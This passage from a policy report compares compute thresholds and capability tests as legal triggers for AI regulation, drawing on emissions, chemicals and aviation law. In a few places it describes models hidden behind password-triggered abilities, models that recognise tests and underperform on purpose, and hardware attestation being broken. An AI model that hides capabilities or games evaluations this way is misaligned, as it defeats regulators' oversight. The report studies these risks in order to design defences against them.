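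A site near the limit of satellite detection could therefore pass the American threshold in about four months, and one that looks like a hospital could pass the EU's in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is trying to hide it.

Electricity use narrows the search for large training runs, but an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and a meter doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. A cloud provider's records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, though a developer can split a run between providers or use its own data centre. The training logs should contain the actual total compute, but the developer writes them itself.

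Outside estimates can therefore be far off. Suppose an outsider knows that a site with 10,000 H100s was busy for 117 days. The chips may have run at anywhere from 30% to 50% of their top speed, and a 16-bit number format would have halved that speed. The developer may also have spent only a quarter of the time on the model being assessed. The estimate then ranges from 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, to 10^26, which is the American threshold. Epoch AI allows for an error of about a factor of 30 either way in the estimates it labels speculative. On that basis, the true value behind its GPT-5 figure of 6.6 × 10^25 could be anywhere from about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27. Outside evidence can show that someone could carry out a large run, but it will seldom show whether a particular model is over a legal threshold.

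### Why a capability check needs the model

A capability leaves no such traces, so a tester has to query the model itself, as they would to measure perplexity, the yardstick OpenAI proposed. Anyone can query a released model through its public interface, but only in the version the developer sells, with its refusals and filters in place. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its Zero Energy hacking tests with the models' safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't arrange. A model that a company uses only internally has no public interface.

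Open-weight models are the exception, because their capability is easier to check than their compute. Anyone can download one, remove its refusals and test it, but the weights don't reveal how much compute was used to train it.

Even with complete access to a model, a test can establish only the minimum it is capable of. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, that users go on discovering what a model can do for months after its release. A developer could also train a model to show a dangerous ability only after someone enters a password.

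Evidence about compute can put a maximum on how much training has taken place, because nobody can do more training than the available chips allow. This matters for any law or treaty that sets a limit, because a capability test can prove that someone broke the limit but not that everyone kept it. But the maximum is only as reliable as the chip count. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that public evidence leaves around a million chips unaccounted for, and a million H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in little more than a day.

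Nobody can test a model they don't know about. Unexplained chips or electricity use may suggest that one exists, and an employee may report it, but its abilities aren't visible from outside until someone uses them.

### What a national regulator can do

A regulator with legal powers can demand records, inspect a data centre, order the developer to provide the model without safeguards, and punish false reports, so it doesn't have to rely on satellites. For compute, it can also compare records that different companies keep. A 10-megawatt site uses about 28 million kilowatt-hours in 117 days. To hide a run of that size, a developer would have to make its own logs agree with the electricity supplier's bills and the chip seller's invoices. Capability has no second set of records, so a regulator that doubts a low score has to repeat the test.

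Compute records can also help find undeclared models. Heim and Koessler mention that President Biden's 2023 order also required companies to report large computing clusters. With such a register, an inspector could ask why a cluster ran at full power for four months when its owner declared no new model. The owner may have a good answer, such as serving customers, but the inspector would still know which cluster to investigate.

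This works less well for models that take little compute to make. The fine-tuned hacking model that none of the four rules on modified models covered took 5 × 10^23 FLOP of extra compute, which 100 H100s could supply in about two months. A regulator would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower or an advertisement, or after an attack. But a compute threshold would not cover that model even if the regulator found it. Within one country, then, the difficulty of checking is not a strong reason to reject capability triggers, provided the regulator has the right to test models and enough staff to do so.

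### What a treaty partner can do

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts the methods by the access they require. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, others need its permission, and the rest depend on rules about advanced hardware. A treaty partner can get some evidence of a country's compute from satellites and intelligence reports without that country's permission. Testing a closed model almost always requires permission, which a government may refuse if its army or intelligence services use the model.

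The tests can also reveal secrets. Harack and colleagues imagine a country testing whether its rival's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The result could expose a weakness in the rival's military equipment. In a test on biological weapons, the questions and answers could teach the other side something dangerous. The country under test will want to read the test before agreeing to it, but then it can prepare the model to pass.

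The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, based the training limits in its draft treaty on compute rather than capability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Models from before the treaty could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system", but nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. They add that a numerical limit prevents disputes over wording, and cite the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty on underground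 nuclear tests.

Under the draft, the coalition's technical staff could still test the capabilities of models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits need to change. Other governments would normally see at most a summary. Using the tests this way seems sensible, because a poor test would delay a correction to the limits but would not decide whether a country had broken the treaty.

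The draft treaty is weaker on finding hidden chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. This threshold fits the training limit, because 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a cluster that size is about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites reliably find. Each government would therefore have to find the small clusters in its own country, using sales records and interviews, while the coalition's inspectors watched. A country could request an inspection of a suspicious site elsewhere, but the treaty's executive council would have to approve it by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

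Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with seven other proposals. Four of the eight set thresholds, all in compute, and their bans on training start at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. One of the four, *A Narrow Path*, also requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that follows the order Heim and Koessler recommend for domestic law. A compute threshold would first bring a model under supervision, and a network of national AI safety institutes would then oversee audits of it.

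None of this would be easy to verify soon. Harack and colleagues judge that countries can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify.

### Compute is becoming harder to read too

A defender of capability triggers could reply that the physical evidence is becoming less useful. If developers can spread a training run over several sites with little loss of efficiency, ten sites of 1,000 H100s could together reach 10^26 FLOP in four months, and each would look like a hospital from above. Harack and colleagues assume that such distributed training will become practical and want verification to cover small data centres as well. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on distributed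 training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also considers a ban on this research, and warns that if a treaty controls only compute, progress will continue through better data and algorithms.

As algorithms improve, developers can build the same model at a smaller site. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four, and the site would shrink from a building with cooling towers to little more than a shipping container.

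Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers. With the methods of 2025, ordinary training needed much faster connections between chips than answering questions did, so inspectors could limit a site's network speed to let it serve customers but not train a large model. In reinforcement learning, however, a model spends much of the time producing answers, which looks more like normal service. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the growing use of compute to answer questions could weaken their plan.

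These trends make training compute much less useful as a measure of one model, but they have less effect on counting chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could track new chips from these factories to declared sites. These trends don't make capability easier to check, since a model trained at ten hidden sites is as hard to test as one trained at a single hidden site.

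### Proving a result without handing over the model

Two rival governments might still agree to test each other's models if neither had to reveal its model or its questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has three goals, one of which is to prove that test results are authentic. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board also defines verification to include checking capabilities and whether safety tests were conducted properly.

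Harack and colleagues propose a secure site that both countries build and guard. The owner of the model first provides a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but changing them would produce a different code. The owner then sends the encrypted model to the shared site, and the other country sends its secret test. The computers there confirm that the model matches the code, run the test and release only the score. Harack and colleagues list a plan for building such a site among the research still to be done.

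Joint testing has gone further, but between allies. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, using access the companies gave voluntarily. The tests provided useful experience in agreeing on methods, but little evidence of whether rival countries would accept each other's results.

With hardware attestation, a chip runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement of exactly what it ran. Some leading AI chips already have this feature. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 while keeping both the model and the questions private. But the machine's owner can tamper with it. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret signing keys from fully updated servers using equipment costing less than $1,000. Harack and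 colleagues therefore propose that both sides inspect the hardware and monitor it continuously.

A cryptographic proof lets anyone check that a committed model produced a given answer, without seeing the weights or trusting the machine that ran it. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports such proofs for models with 13 billion parameters, each produced in under 15 minutes. If each question needed one proof, the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond would take about two days. The leading models are far larger, and a hacking test can involve hours of work by the model instead of one answer.

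All these methods show that a particular model got a particular score, but not that the tester tried hard enough or that the developer has no better model elsewhere. Harack and colleagues would partly fill this gap with a proof of training, which links the tested model to a full record of how the developer trained it. An inspector repeats randomly chosen parts of the training run and checks that the results match. If a developer faked 5% of the record, repeating 60 of 1,000 equal parts would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time, using 6% of the original compute. The method requires the same calculation to give the same result twice, which Harack and colleagues warn may not yet be possible on the most advanced training hardware. The inspector would also have to account for the developer's other chips to rule out a second, secret model, so even a treaty that limited capability would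 need a reliable count of compute.

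## Performance tests as legal triggers in other industries

Laws have long used test results to decide whether carmakers, chemical companies and aircraft makers may sell a product, or which further duties apply to it. Regulators in these industries can usually obtain the product, which is often difficult with a closed AI model, but some of the tests still failed badly.

### The cars that recognised the emissions test

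Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. To get one, the manufacturer submits the results of its own tests, which it must run under published federal procedures. In the main test, a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while the car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers. The laboratory measures the exhaust in three phases: a cold start, a stretch with the engine warm, and, after a ten-minute pause, a repeat of the first phase from a hot start. The diesel cars discussed below had a nitrogen oxide (NOx) limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre.

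Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them around California for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The report labels the cars A, B and C, and Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the team, identifies the models. California's regulator also ran the laboratory test on two of the cars. The table gives average NOx in grams per kilometre, with the multiple of the limit in brackets.

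| Test | Volkswagen Jetta | Volkswagen Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory cycle | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | Not tested |
| Highway | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Rural hills | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (10) |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | Not tested |
| San Francisco streets | Not tested | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |

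In the hills, the Jetta emitted about 68 times as much NOx per kilometre as in the laboratory. The road tests started with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions, because the pollution controls work poorly when cold. Measurement error in the portable instruments could not explain the gap either. When the team ran these instruments alongside the laboratory's equipment on the Passat, they measured 0.015 grams per kilometre, compared with the laboratory's 0.018.

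Thompson and colleagues suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be saving the fluid it injects to remove NOx, and did not accuse anyone of cheating. They took the good laboratory results as confirmation that both Volkswagens were working as intended. The BMW exceeded the limit about tenfold in the hills, so a high reading on one hard route proves little. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after regulators had questioned it for more than a year and threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models.

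Volkswagen's plea agreement with the US Department of Justice describes the method. The engineers knew that regulators would use specific, published driving cycles, so they wrote software that recognised those cycles. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test and cut them back the rest of the time. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. They changed the software to start in road mode and to check the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer during a dynamometer test.

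Volkswagen agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. That is about $7,300 for each of roughly 590,000 cars. By comparison, the road study received about $69,000 in funding, according to Thiruvengadam. Prosecutors also indicted six Volkswagen executives and employees.

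### Testing on the road and after the sale

In September 2015 the EPA told carmakers it would add tests designed to find such software, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports. Christopher Grundler, a senior EPA official, told reporters that the companies did not need to know what the tests were.

The EU went further and moved part of the test onto public roads. DieselNet's *EU: Cars and Light Trucks: RDE Testing* dates the Real Driving Emissions test to 2017 and credits it with forcing manufacturers to fit more robust emission controls. The rules specify how much of the trip must be in towns, in the country and on motorways but leave the route and traffic open, so software cannot recognize the test by a fixed pattern of speeds.

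A varied test is also less precise, so the EU multiplied the legal limit by an allowance. For NOx this was 2.1 at first and then 1.5, according to TransportPolicy.net's *EU: Light-duty: Real-Driving Emissions*, and AECC's *Real Driving Emissions* records a later cut to 1.43. With a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre for diesel cars, the permitted reading fell from 168 to about 114. The allowance works like a guard band that favours the manufacturer. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued over it, and in 2018 the EU General Court ruled that the European Commission had no power to loosen a limit set by the legislature. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2022 because the cities were not entitled to bring the case, without deciding whether the Commission had that power. An AI regulator that adds a margin of error to a statutory cutoff could face the same objection, unless the statute provides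 for the margin.

The EU also began to check cars after sale. National authorities must test cars on the road every year, and since 2019 independent groups can run officially recognised tests through accredited laboratories, according to the Commission's *Clean Mobility*. Transportstyrelsen, Sweden's transport agency, states in *In-service conformity* that the checks cover a car for five years or 100,000 kilometres, whichever comes first. A university team like Thompson's can now produce a result with official standing, whereas in 2014 it could only publish a report and hope that a regulator would follow it up.

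### Chemicals: a size filter, then a test of properties

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, comes closest to a compute threshold followed by capability tests. Companies must register any substance that they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. Under Article 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the quantity determines how much they must find out about it:

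| Tonnes a year, per company | What the company must add | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic data | Whether the substance causes mutations in bacteria |
| 10 | More toxicity data and a chemical safety assessment | A 28-day study in rats |
| 100 | Proposals for longer tests | A 90-day study |
| 1,000 | Proposals for the most demanding tests | Effects on fertility and offspring |

At 100 tonnes or more, the company proposes the extra tests and the European Chemicals Agency decides whether to approve them, mainly to avoid unnecessary animal experiments. Article 12 also had a second way to trigger testing. For substances already on the market when REACH began, companies making between 1 and 10 tonnes could leave out most of the toxicity data unless a computer prediction or other evidence suggested certain hazards. An inexpensive prediction could therefore trigger data requirements that tonnage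 alone would not have.

The test results then determine the substance's legal category. For acute poisoning, laboratories estimate the dose that kills half the test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. According to guidance from ECHA, the chemicals agency, a substance that people might swallow belongs in category 1, the most dangerous, if that dose is 5 or less. Category 2 runs up to 50, category 3 up to 300 and category 4 up to 2,000. The category determines the warning label. Under Article 14 of the same European Union law, a substance that needs a safety assessment also needs an exposure assessment if it falls into a listed hazard class. The exposure assessment estimates how much of the substance will reach people and the environment.

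Suppose a company makes 40 tonnes of a solvent a year, and a toxicity test gives a lethal dose of 200 mg/kg. The solvent goes into category 3, and the company has to assess exposure as part of a safety assessment. Another company making 8 tonnes a year must use the same label but doesn't have to write a safety assessment. The labelling rules have no minimum tonnage, but they rely on existing toxicity data, and nobody has to run new tests on a substance made in very small amounts.

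Even this test is less exact than it looks. Karmaus and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies*, compared repeated studies of the same chemicals and found that two studies agreed on a chemical's hazard category only about 60% of the time. Their margin of uncertainty was a factor of about 1.7 either way, so a result of 200 could mean anything from about 115 to 350, a range that crosses the line between categories 3 and 4. European law has used the test for decades despite this uncertainty. A wrong category usually means a wrong label and some extra or missing paperwork, so critics of AI benchmarks should not demand more precision than this for equally light duties.

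The bigger failure was in checking. Companies pay for the tests and write the files themselves, and the law originally required the agency to check only 5% of the files. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, reported that 58% of 1,814 files reviewed from the first registration round in 2010 failed at least one of seven requirements. BfR, the German risk assessment institute, later reviewed files for substances made in quantities of 1,000 tonnes or more. On average, 31% of the files complied for a given property, 32% did not, and the rest had no clear verdict yet. In about 70% of cases, companies had used an option to depart from the standard tests, such as arguing from data on a similar chemical, often without adequate justification.

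In 2020, the Commission raised the minimum share of files to be checked from 5% to 20%. A five-year review described in EU Transition Pathways' *Sectorial reports* finds that the quality of the files has improved, though many substances are still waiting for a full evaluation. Developers of AI models could likewise argue that a standard test does not suit their model, and a regulator without the staff to read those arguments would in effect accept them.

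REACH uses tonnage as a rough measure of how many people will come into contact with a substance, not how toxic it is, whereas a compute threshold uses compute as a proxy for the ability itself. The closest AI equivalent to tonnage is the number of users. A highly toxic chemical made in small amounts can harm a limited number of people, but a small model that is good at hacking can harm a great many, and anyone can copy it. Even for chemicals, the EU was uneasy about small quantities. *Article 138*, as reproduced on reachonline.eu, requires the Commission to review whether safety assessments should extend below 10 tonnes, with an earlier deadline for substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm.

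### Approval before sale, and approval by the maker

In the United States, car manufacturers certify that each car meets federal safety standards and then sell it without prior government approval. One standard covers a frontal crash into a rigid barrier, in which the forces on the dummy's head and chest must stay below set limits. Manufacturers do not have to run the government's tests themselves, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later buys some new cars from dealers, has laboratories test them under published procedures, and can order a recall if one fails.

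In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it. The authority, or a technical firm working for it, tests sample vehicles, and an approval from one country is valid in all of them. Manufacturers could choose which country's authority to use and paid the testing firm, so the authority and the firm both had a reason to be lenient. Volkswagen sold about 8.5 million diesel cars in Europe with software that detected when they were being tested, and all of them had been approved.

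The ICCT, the research group that commissioned the American road tests, describes the reform that followed (ICCT 2018). Since September 2020, the new framework has required each country to test at least one vehicle on the market for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. It also lets the Commission run its own checks and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. The EU kept approval before sale and added checks after sale similar to the American ones. That seems the right combination for products whose defects show up only in use, although it costs more than either measure alone.

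Aircraft need approval before sale in the United States too, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that the FAA would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The first version could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended the system to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, though the software relied on a single sensor.

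Boeing had tested in a simulator whether pilots could cope if the system switched on by mistake. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board found that these tests moved the tail but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore never had to deal with the several alarms that a failed sensor sets off at once. Boeing assumed that crews would respond correctly within seconds, but according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

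The House committee also cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees who did delegated work for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled an FAA group, which decides on pilot training, about the expansion of MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only person charged.

Congress responded in December 2020 by keeping delegation but restricting it. The FAA must now review the assumptions about how people will react before it delegates the safety assessment of a critical system, and it approves the individual employees who act on its behalf. A similar rule would suit AI, where developers will probably keep running many of the tests. The regulator could let the company run a test, but should itself approve the assumptions about who will misuse the model and with what tools. It should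 also require a new test when the developer expands a feature after the first assessment, as Boeing expanded MCAS.

### How far the analogy goes

A chemical's lethal dose and a gram of NOx will be the same in twenty years. When the EU replaced its laboratory test for car emissions in 2017, it could keep the NOx limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre because both tests used the same unit. A test of an AI model's hacking ability has no unit in common with its successor, and it may need replacing within months. An AI law therefore can't use fixed numerical tables like those in chemicals law, but it can copy the practice of keeping test methods in a separate document that is easier to change.

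AI models are easier to test than cars in one respect. Every unmodified copy of a model has the same weights, so a single good test covers them all. An individual car, however, may have a fault of its own, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three vehicles.

The second difference is that an AI system may behave differently because it is being tested. Chemicals can't do this, and cars did it only because engineers wrote software for it. Some AI models recognise tests though nobody intended them to. Prosecutors in the Volkswagen case could point to emails and meetings to show that employees knew about the cheating. There may be no such evidence if a model underperforms on a test without anyone having told it to.

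A rule in American emissions law fits this case better, requiring manufacturers to list and justify every part of a design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the pollution controls in response. A similar rule could require AI developers to disclose anything they know of that makes a model perform differently in tests, including training on similar questions, and to report how often the model appears to recognise a test. Regulators can prove that a disclosure was incomplete more easily than they can prove an intention to cheat. Severe penalties for deliberate rigging still make sense, since a fine has to outweigh the profit from years of sales multiplied by the chance of escaping detection.

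Unannounced retesting would also work, within limits. A regulator can use a released model through an ordinary customer account to check whether the developer sells the same version that it submitted for approval, much as NHTSA buys cars from dealers. A test with the safeguards off needs the developer's help, so the developer will know about it in advance, but the regulator can still keep the questions secret. The EU's road test is a good example of what to publish. It specifies the instruments, the limit and the permitted range of conditions, but sets no fixed course that anyone could prepare for.

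Checks after sale matter more for AI than for cars, because new tools and further training can make a model more capable after its approval, while a car mostly wears out. Outsiders should be able to start such a check. Under a 2024 European Union regulation on vehicle emissions, authorities should consider well-supported complaints from the public when they choose which vehicles to test, and an AI law could treat documented test results from universities or security firms the same way. If the check finds a problem, the developer of a closed model can withdraw or repair it faster than a carmaker can recall a car. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its most demanding tests have to come before release.

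## Combining compute and capability in one rule

EU chemicals law uses tonnage to decide which substances need testing, and the test results to decide what the company must do next. An AI law could likewise use compute to decide which models need testing and capability results to decide which duties apply, or it could combine the two differently. A rule that uses both compute and capability to set duties is called a hybrid trigger. A small difference in its wording can change how many dangerous models the law covers and how many models someone has to test.

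### Four ways to combine the conditions

Let C mean that a model's training compute is above the legal line, and K that its capability is above a line of its own. A law can combine them in four main ways:

- Either (C or K): the law covers a model that meets at least one condition.
- Both (C and K): the law covers only models that meet both conditions.
- Filter: every model that meets C must take the test, and the law covers those that also meet K.
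- Rebuttable presumption: the law covers every model that meets C, unless the developer proves that it doesn't meet K.

A "both" rule and a filter cover the same models, but a filter can require testing far fewer of them. Under a filter, the regulator checks compute first and tests only the models above the compute threshold. A "both" rule sets no order for checking compute and capability, so a regulator could end up testing every model.

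The filter also creates a duty to test. If a rule simply applies to models that meet both thresholds, a developer who never tests its model has no score and so no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a "quite perverse" incentive not to look for them. The filter avoids this problem because failing to test is a violation.

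When a model's test result is unclear, a filter leaves the model out, while a presumption keeps it in because the developer has not proved that it should be exempt.

### What the laws and bills do

The table shows how three texts treat the four possible kinds of model. Each text has its own compute threshold, and the FRONTIER Act has no capability threshold.

| Compute | Capability | SB 1047, May 2024 version | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
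|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line | High | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Above the line | Low | Covered | Covered unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Covered |
| Below the line | High | Covered | In the regulated class, but with no duty to notify yet | Not covered |
| Below the line | Low | Not covered | Not covered unless the Commission designates it | Not covered |

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 was an "either" rule, although its capability condition concerned expected performance, not test scores.

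Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model belongs in the regulated class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent "capabilities or an impact". Compute above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, which the developer can try to rebut. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the EU's compute threshold as sufficient but not necessary for coverage, whereas the interim threshold in President Biden's order was both. The EU threshold stops being sufficient, however, if the developer's rebuttal succeeds.

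Heim and Koessler point out that the Act doesn't define what counts as equivalent. Since the Commission must consider how many people and businesses use a model, it could perhaps designate a popular model that meets neither C nor K. Heim and Koessler also want the EU's code of practice to sort models within the class by capability, so that the most demanding safeguards apply only to the most dangerous ones. The code's risk tiers do roughly this, and so add a filter to the presumption.

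The FRONTIER Act uses compute to decide which models it covers and company size to decide which duties their developers have. Under the U.S. House text, a large developer must then set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, assess each frontier model against them, and use the results when deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. The developer chooses the thresholds, but the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must issue minimum requirements for this process and review them every year. The Under Secretary could probably use that power to require particular tests, which would make the Act much more like a true filter without another vote in Congress.

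### How many mistakes each rule makes

Suppose developers release 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous enough to warrant regulation and 980 are harmless. The compute threshold flags 18 of the dangerous models and 30 harmless ones. The capability test flags 16 of the dangerous models and 49 harmless ones, or 5% of the 980.

If the two measures' errors are independent, a "both" rule catches 20 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 14.4 dangerous models on average. It wrongly covers 5% of the 30 harmless models above the compute threshold, or 1.5. An "either" rule misses a dangerous model only when both measures miss it, so it catches 20 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 19.6. It wrongly covers 30 + 49 − 1.5 = 77.5 harmless models.

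| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| Test alone | 16 | 49 | 1,000 |
| Filter | 14.4 | 1.5 | 48 |
| Either | 19.6 | 77.5 | 952 |

The "either" rule needs 952 tests because the 48 models above the compute threshold are already covered. If each test again takes six people four weeks, the filter needs about 26 full-time testers and the "either" rule about 508.

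Which models a presumption covers depends on how hard it is to rebut. Of the 48 models above the compute threshold, 28.5 harmless models and 3.6 dangerous ones score low on the test. If every low score rebuts the presumption, it covers the same models as the filter. If no low score does, it covers the same models as the compute threshold alone. If half do, it covers about 16 dangerous and 16 harmless models.

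### When both measures make the same mistakes

A compute threshold and a general capability test are unlikely to make independent errors. Heim and Koessler note that gains in capability come largely from more training compute, so a large but harmless model will often do well on a general capability test. The two measures therefore flag many of the same harmless models, and adding the test removes few of the compute threshold's false positives.

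A compute threshold and a capability test may also miss the same dangerous models. A small model trained only for hacking could fall below the compute threshold and do badly on tests of science and mathematics. But some misses will overlap less than chance would predict. A general capability test should catch a distilled model that matches leading models, and a compute threshold should catch a huge model that underperforms on purpose.

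The table shows the number of dangerous models covered, followed by the number of harmless ones, as the overlap in errors grows.

| Rule | Independent errors | Half of the possible overlap | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 14.4 and 1.5 | 15 and 15 | 16 and 30 |
| Either | 19.6 and 77.5 | 19 and 64 | 18 and 49 |

With full overlap, both combinations are worse than compute alone, which covers 18 dangerous and 30 harmless models without any tests. The filter drops two of the dangerous models and none of the harmless ones. The "either" rule adds 19 harmless models and no dangerous ones.

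A capability test is most useful in a hybrid trigger when it misclassifies different models than the compute threshold does. A virology test is better in this respect than a general one, because a large model that knows little virology will fail the test no matter how good it is at mathematics.

### Compute as a first filter

Most serious proposals, including Heim and Koessler's, apply a compute threshold first. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also recommends compute as the initial threshold because capability tests, though more informative, cost more and lack common standards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. The report concludes that if legislators use compute at all, it may work best as a cheap initial screen.

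The weakness of a compute filter is that nobody tests the models below its threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using more compute when the model answers questions. Heim and Koessler expected in 2024 that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual. But by Faisal's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some leading ones, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

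Compute may therefore flag fewer than the assumed 18 of 20 dangerous models. If it flagged only 10, the filter would catch 10 × 0.8 = 8. An "either" rule would catch those 10 and 80% of the other 10, for a total of 18. The case for a pure filter depends on keeping the compute threshold low enough to flag most dangerous models.

One solution is two compute thresholds. The law would cover every model above the upper one, require capability tests for those between the two, and ignore the rest. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests a similar safety buffer, since improvements after training can be equivalent to increasing training compute 5 to 30 times. With an upper threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a 30-fold buffer would put the lower one at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

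Suppose 150 of the 1,000 models fall between the two thresholds, including one of the two dangerous models that the upper threshold missed. Testing only these 150 would, on average, find 0.8 more dangerous models and wrongly flag about 7.5 harmless ones. The law would then cover 18.8 dangerous and 37.5 harmless models in total. It would cover almost as many dangerous models as the "either" rule, with less than a sixth of the testing and about half as many harmless models covered.

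Capability tests could also help set the compute threshold instead of classifying individual models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers the tests unsuitable as a main trigger because they can miss unknown dangers, but useful for adjusting a compute threshold over time. The FRONTIER Act would allow a limited version of this. The Under Secretary would have to review the compute threshold at least every two years and aim to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. But the threshold can only go up, so test results could remove models from the law's coverage but not add any.

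### Vanschoren's dual trigger

Vanschoren's dual trigger combines general capability tests with safety benchmarks, not compute with capability. The report recommends classifying models "based on a combination" of the two results but doesn't specify whether a model must meet one condition or both.

Vanschoren's stated aim is to find models that are dangerous in a particular way without being among the most capable, which points to an "either" rule. But the proposed testing works more like a filter, since most models with low scores on the cheap tests would skip the detailed ones. Legislators would have to choose between an "either" rule and a "both" rule. A "both" rule could exempt a very capable model that its developer had trained to refuse dangerous requests, while an "either" rule could cover many weak models that answer such requests badly.

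Testing in stages is the more useful part of the proposal, and a law could combine it with a compute threshold. In the invented example, the 952 models below the threshold would get only cheap general tests. Running six benchmarks on each model would cost $6,000 at Hobbhahn and colleagues' upper limit, or about $5.7 million in total. The tests would flag about 49 models. Those and the 48 models above the threshold would then be tested thoroughly for particular dangers, which would require about 52 full-time testers instead of 508.

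If the thorough test identified 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, the law would cover about 18 dangerous models and 4 harmless ones. That is better than any of the simpler rules, but it again assumes that errors are independent. It also requires a good test for each danger, and Vanschoren found in 2025 that tests for manipulation and loss of control were still at an early stage.

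### Covering companies instead of models

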